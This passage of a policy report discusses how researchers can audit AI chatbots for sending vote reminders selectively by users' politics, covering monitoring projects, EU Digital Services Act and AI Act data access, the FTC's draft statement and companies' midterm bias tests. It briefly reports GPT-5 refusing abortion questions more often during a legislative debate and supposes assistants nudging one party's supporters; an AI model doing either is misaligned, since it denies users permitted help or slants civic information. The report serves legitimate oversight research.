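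| Replace the stated party with an occupation or hobby typical of its supporters | The gap remains | The assistant responds to indirect clues about politics |

These tests would cover only the identities that the auditor created. An assistant might treat a lifelong party member differently from someone who mentioned a candidate once.

### Continuous monitoring

A one-week audit can miss a reminder that appears the following week. States United saw Google return to written answers on a few days in February before switching back to links, so an auditor who tested on only one day could have misjudged the whole month. Metaxa and Engler therefore propose monitoring systems that submit the same questions daily or weekly and save every answer. Chara Podimata, who worked on the 2024 study with Cen, told Kulp that such research should become "a staple of every election happening in the US".

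Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, queries chatbots on hundreds of topics each week. It found that GPT-5 refused abortion questions more often in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler say this can't prove a causal link. With hundreds of topics, some jumps will coincide with news by chance, so a monitor needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

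Another project, the LLM Election Observatory, was collecting assistants' answers about the midterms in September 2026. Hagar took his five questions from it, and most of the articles in his trials appear among the assistants' citations in its data. One of the questions asks how voters can stay informed about the midterms, so the stored answers could show how often assistants volunteer official links.

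If a monitor's questions never include a political identity, it can detect a change that affects all users, but not a difference between the answers given to supporters of different parties. Adding identities need not cost much. Asking 12 models ten questions as a Democrat, a Republican and a user with no stated party, 20 times a day for 100 days, would produce 720,000 answers. At Cen and colleagues' average cost per answer, this would cost about $2,000, although longer answers and newer models could cost considerably more. The monitor would also need some accounts in the real apps to record banners and notifications, which don't appear in API responses.

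## Legal access to company records in the European Union and the United States

Test accounts can show that an assistant reminds more of one party's supporters to vote, but an auditor needs the company's own records to learn how many real users it treated that way, what rule it followed and whether the reminders changed turnout. EU law lets some researchers request such records, but US law gives them no general right to do so.

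### What the records would show

A delivery log lists each reminder a company sent, with its time and the account that received it. It covers every user, so an auditor can count the recipients instead of estimating their number from a sample.

The targeting rule is the condition the software checks before it shows a reminder. Reading the rule would reveal whether the company chose users by their predicted party or by something else, such as their state's registration deadline.

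Reading an assistant's instructions can replace months of testing. According to an opinion piece in The New Republic (2026), someone changed the instructions for xAI's assistant, Grok, in 2025 to stop it from naming Elon Musk, who controls xAI, as a top spreader of misinformation. The change applied to every user, so it was a uniform slant and not differential nudging, but the text made its aim plain. By contrast, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, had to infer from the code of Copilot's web page that separate software was blocking election questions, and they could not see the rule it followed.

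Experiment records would show whether the company withheld the reminder from a random group of users. Comparing such a group with other users is the only good way to measure the reminder's effect on turnout, and the group can't be created after the election. Suppose that OpenAI withheld a reminder from a random 1% of its American users. With 44% of adults using ChatGPT, that group would contain about 1.1 million eligible voters. If researchers could match all of them to voter files, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of 0.25 points. If they could match only one in ten, as in Facebook's 2010 trial, the standard error would be about 0.15 points and they would probably miss an effect of that size.

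An assistant may also include an unprompted vote reminder in an answer, without any targeting rule or log entry. If it does this more often for one side's supporters, the model's training may be the cause. The auditor would then need the model version and the system instructions (hidden text the company adds to each conversation) to repeat the test under the same conditions.

### A minimal request and its obstacles

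A request for a few totals and documents is easier to justify than a request for users' conversations. The table lists what an auditor of reminders would need.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Number of users who opened the product and number who got each reminder, by region, hour, language and app version | How many people the company reminded, and where |
| Text of each targeting rule, with the dates of any changes | Why some users got the reminder and others did not |
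| System instructions in force during the campaign | Whether the company told the assistant to treat some users differently |
| Logs of experiments, including the size of any untreated group | Whether anyone can measure the effect on turnout |

None of these records names a user, and the company could leave out any total that covers fewer than, say, 100 people.

The company may have no record of which party its users support, so the auditor would have to compare regions. If the company reminded all of side A's supporters and none of side B's, the reminder would reach 60% of users in a region where 60% support A, and 40% in a region where 40% do. Because the log covers every user, a gap that large could not be due to chance, but it could be due to age or a registration deadline. The text of the rule for choosing recipients would show which explanation is right. If every region were evenly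 split, the regional totals would not reveal the selection.

Volunteers could supply the missing label by telling the auditor which party they support, and they could agree to the release of their own delivery records. A few hundred volunteers from each party would be enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. Europeans can already demand a copy of their personal data from a company under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

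The same law gives political opinions special protection, so companies and researchers may process them only under exceptions such as explicit consent and some scientific research. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, so guessing someone's party from their chats would probably be covered. A company that labelled all its European users by party to help an auditor would also create the data it would need to send selective reminders.

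Chats are private too, and they can contain medical or family details. The auditor could avoid reading the chats by writing software that marks each answer containing a reminder. The company would run the software on its own servers and release only the totals.

A company could still hand over incomplete records. The auditor can check for this by searching the records for reminders that test accounts received. If the records left out a random tenth of all reminders, the chance that 50 reminders received by the test accounts would all appear is about 0.5%. This check works only if the company doesn't know which accounts belong to the auditor.

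### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes. Because foreseeable effects count, a researcher can study the risk of selective reminders without first proving that a company has sent any. Stanusch and colleagues note that the European Commission's April 2024 election guidelines also identified AI-generated content as a source of systemic risk.

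Article 40 of the act gives researchers two ways to obtain data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers ask the company directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For other data, a national regulator must approve them as "vetted researchers" and send the company a request on their behalf. The first route is of little use for studying an assistant's reminders, because they appear in private accounts.

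A vetted researcher must meet seven conditions:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure
- show that the request is necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU or companies' measures against them
- publish the results free of charge.

The definition of a research organisation has no geographical requirement, according to Tech Policy Press, so an American university could apply under Article 40 to study reminders before a European election. It could not use Article 40 only to study the US midterms, even if the same software runs in both places.

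Slides published by EU DisinfoLab (2025) set out the procedure. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides whether to approve the researcher, then sends the company a request for the data. Most of the largest services are established in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually decides. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. According to the law firm Matheson, the dispute can also go to mediation, and a company that thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to challenge the request in the Irish courts.

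Until October 2025, researchers had no practical way to apply for non-public data. The European Board for Digital Services' *Researchers' access to platforms' data* (2025) announced that a delegated act, a more detailed regulation under the main law, had taken effect on 29 October. The act set a common procedure and, as the European Commission explains, specified what companies must publish to help researchers apply, including a list of the data they hold, though the list need not be complete. Tech Policy Press points out that if a company objects to a request, neither the researcher nor the regulator has much chance to check whether the objection is true. An auditor studying vote reminders could at least use screenshots to prove that the company had sent them, which would make it harder for the company to deny having any record of them.

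### How requests have gone so far

One team applied for data about TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened. They filed the application with the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator rejected it on 19 February 2026. The decision took about 80 working days, which is the period the delegated act allows. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven conditions, even though two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

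Researchers have applied much less often than they expected to. In a September 2025 survey by Coimisiún na Meán, reported by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2025), 103 researchers planned to make 602 requests in the first year. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission (2026). The researchers who chose to answer the survey may have been unusually keen, but the difficulty of applying probably also put people off. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers at several stages.

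Matheson, writing some time after February 2026, said that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any company to hand over data, though that may have changed since. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. They do not mention any data that Google has supplied.

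The Commission has enforced the simpler right to public data, fining X €120 million in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers' access. No company seems to have been fined for refusing a vetted researcher's request.

These timescales make Article 40 more useful for investigating an election afterwards than for protecting one. If researchers applied for data about ChatGPT in the first week of January 2027, the regulator's decision would be due in late April, around the time of France's presidential election. The company could then take more weeks to object. Researchers should apply before a campaign starts and ask the company to preserve its logs, which it may otherwise delete before the regulator decides.

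### Which assistants the act covers

ChatGPT is the first assistant to be designated in its own right under the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to request its records.

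It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function alone, according to Search Engine Journal. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that much ChatGPT use involves no web search, but argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can investigate related systems, which supports their argument but does not settle it.

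A vote reminder that appears after a user asks for a recipe is a hard case, because the user has not searched for anything and OpenAI wrote the message itself. The Next Web explains that the act was designed for companies that handle other people's material, not for software that produces its own.

Claude, Gemini and Grok do not appear to have their own designations. But before the ChatGPT decision, the Commission said the act could apply to AI models built into a service it had already designated, Agence Europe reported. That could include Grok inside X, Copilot inside Bing and AI Overviews inside Google Search, but probably not the separate apps.

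From January, OpenAI must also undergo an independent audit every year. It will choose the auditor itself, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. A public archive of its advertisements will help researchers find paid political messages, but not reminders that OpenAI sends on its own behalf. Under Article 40, the Commission and the Irish regulator, unlike researchers, can also require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

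### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies to the companies that make general-purpose AI models, however many users they have, so it covers Anthropic and xAI as well as OpenAI and Google. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

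These powers could help to explain a slant that comes from the model. The act's voluntary code of practice lists "harmful manipulation", which it defines to include personalised targeting of large populations, among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. Stanusch and colleagues, writing before the powers took effect, were more doubtful, arguing that the act does not address risks from information.

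The AI Act would be less useful for investigating a selective reminder. An app can decide who sees a banner without involving the model, so an evaluation of the model might find nothing wrong. The Act's inspection powers also belong to the Commission, so outside researchers cannot use them to request data.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In the United States, the closest thing to a rule against slanted assistants is a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. In the draft, published on 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) said that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's outputs to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives". The commissioners approved it for public comment by a 2–0 vote.

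In its draft, the FTC argues that people reasonably expect an AI system to aim for true and accurate answers, so a company that steers it towards "unexpected objectives" without an adequate disclaimer is likely to deceive them, according to passages quoted by the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC is mainly concerned with measures against discrimination. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that companies could break the law by training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the draft also responds to a December 2025 executive order about state AI laws.

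The FTC could argue that a company that secretly reminded only one party's supporters had steered its product away from what users expect. But the draft is about accuracy, and a reminder can be accurate even if half the users never receive it. A disclaimer might also make the practice lawful under this theory, though it would at least tell users that other people were seeing something different.

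The comment period closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the FTC as processing the responses. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency intends to apply existing law, and it would not give researchers access to company records.

The FTC can obtain records itself because Section 6(b) of its founding law lets it order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of an offence. It is already using this power to study companion chatbots, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The agency could use a similar order to request companies' rules for targeting vote reminders and the number of reminders sent, but it does not appear to have announced one.

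### Federal purchasing and letters from Congress

A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", bars federal agencies from buying AI models that fail its standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can meet part of the standard by disclosing a model's system instructions and evaluations. These disclosures might reveal a slant in the version the government buys, but the public version can have different instructions. A purchasing contract also doesn't show which members of the public get a reminder to vote.

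On 13 May 2026, Representatives Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X. In the letter, published by Rep. Lawler's office (2026), they asked whether each company had audited the answers that the public versions of its models give about candidates for federal office, and whether it would publish the methods and findings before November. They did not ask about vote reminders or differences between users.

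The companies had 30 days to reply but no legal duty to do so. In a second letter, dated 7 July, the two men told four federal agencies that the companies had acknowledged "the limits of voluntary safeguards", but did not say whether any company had agreed to publish an audit (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026). They urged the agencies to develop their own monitoring and to learn more about how the companies test for political bias.

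American researchers have no general right of access to company records, so they depend on a company's cooperation, as in Meta's 2020 advertising study, or on evidence that emerges in court. Lawsuits are an unreliable source. For example, the Republican National Committee's case about Gmail's spam filter ended before Google had to hand over any records.

### Free speech and political pressure

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal. They argue that no language model has a neutral version a company could return to, because training always involves choices about what a good answer looks like. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social networks' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. The groups say the same protection covers the choices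 behind an AI model, and that a government agency may not decide which answers are accurate enough. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers with an undisclosed ideology to change their editing or print a warning.

Their objection is strongest against rules about framing, because somebody would have to judge whether an answer was balanced. It is weaker against a request for the number of reminders sent in each region, which requires no opinion about what the assistant should say. The groups consider some transparency and disclosure measures more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but courts could still block them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech. A company might similarly challenge a demand for its reasons for targeting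 a reminder, but a request for only a count would be easier to defend.

Officials could also use demands for records to punish answers they dislike. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A New Republic article that recounts the case argues that a vague neutrality standard is a constant threat that leads companies to do more than the law requires. It also points out that the FTC's only example of a company that might be tempted to distort its outputs was Anthropic, while xAI appeared only in a footnote about marketing. The article is openly hostile to the administration, but readers can check its description of the FTC's footnotes.

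Even the bipartisan letter from Congress shows the problem. Lawler and Gottheimer asked the companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign and congressional websites. As sitting politicians, they had an interest in how chatbots treated such sites. A request limited to counts and rules, and identical for every company, leaves less room for this kind of influence. It also helps if researchers make the request and publish the results, as Article 40 requires.

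### What the companies published for the midterms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each explained how they would handle the 2026 midterms. The table compares their statements and published tests. Details of Anthropic's plans come from *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026).

| Company | Official voting information | Published test for political bias | Reminder counts or rules by users' politics |
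|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In ChatGPT's answers, when people ask | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | Banner in Claude that links to TurboVote | Yes | None |
| Google | In Search, AI Mode and the Gemini app | None mentioned in its election statement | None |

OpenAI's test, described in October 2025, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging in slant from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI model grades the answers for signs of bias, such as presenting only one side or expressing a political opinion as the assistant's own. OpenAI found less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

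Anthropic's test, published a month later, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay defending a Democratic policy and the other for one defending the Republican alternative. An AI grader checks whether the model answers both prompts equally readily and thoroughly.

Both tests come close to measuring differential nudging, because a liberal and a conservative user might well phrase their questions in these ways. But the tests indicate a user's politics only through the wording of the question, so they would miss an assistant that treated two users differently when they typed the same words. To detect that, the companies would have to repeat the tests with a stored note about the user's party, as Hagar did. Neither test measures how often the assistant offers a deadline or an official link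 without being asked, and OpenAI's leaves out web search, which ChatGPT often uses for questions about current events.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge" users in a particular direction. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements, so campaigns cannot buy selective reminders in ChatGPT, but this policy does not cover OpenAI's own messages. Richardson wrote that Google enforces its rules against misleading voters "consistently regardless of political affiliation", but those rules apply to content that other people post.

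The other large companies have published less. When Bernard compared their policies in June 2026, Meta's election statement contained nothing about safeguards for its Meta AI assistant, Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments from the previous election, and xAI had no clear election policy.
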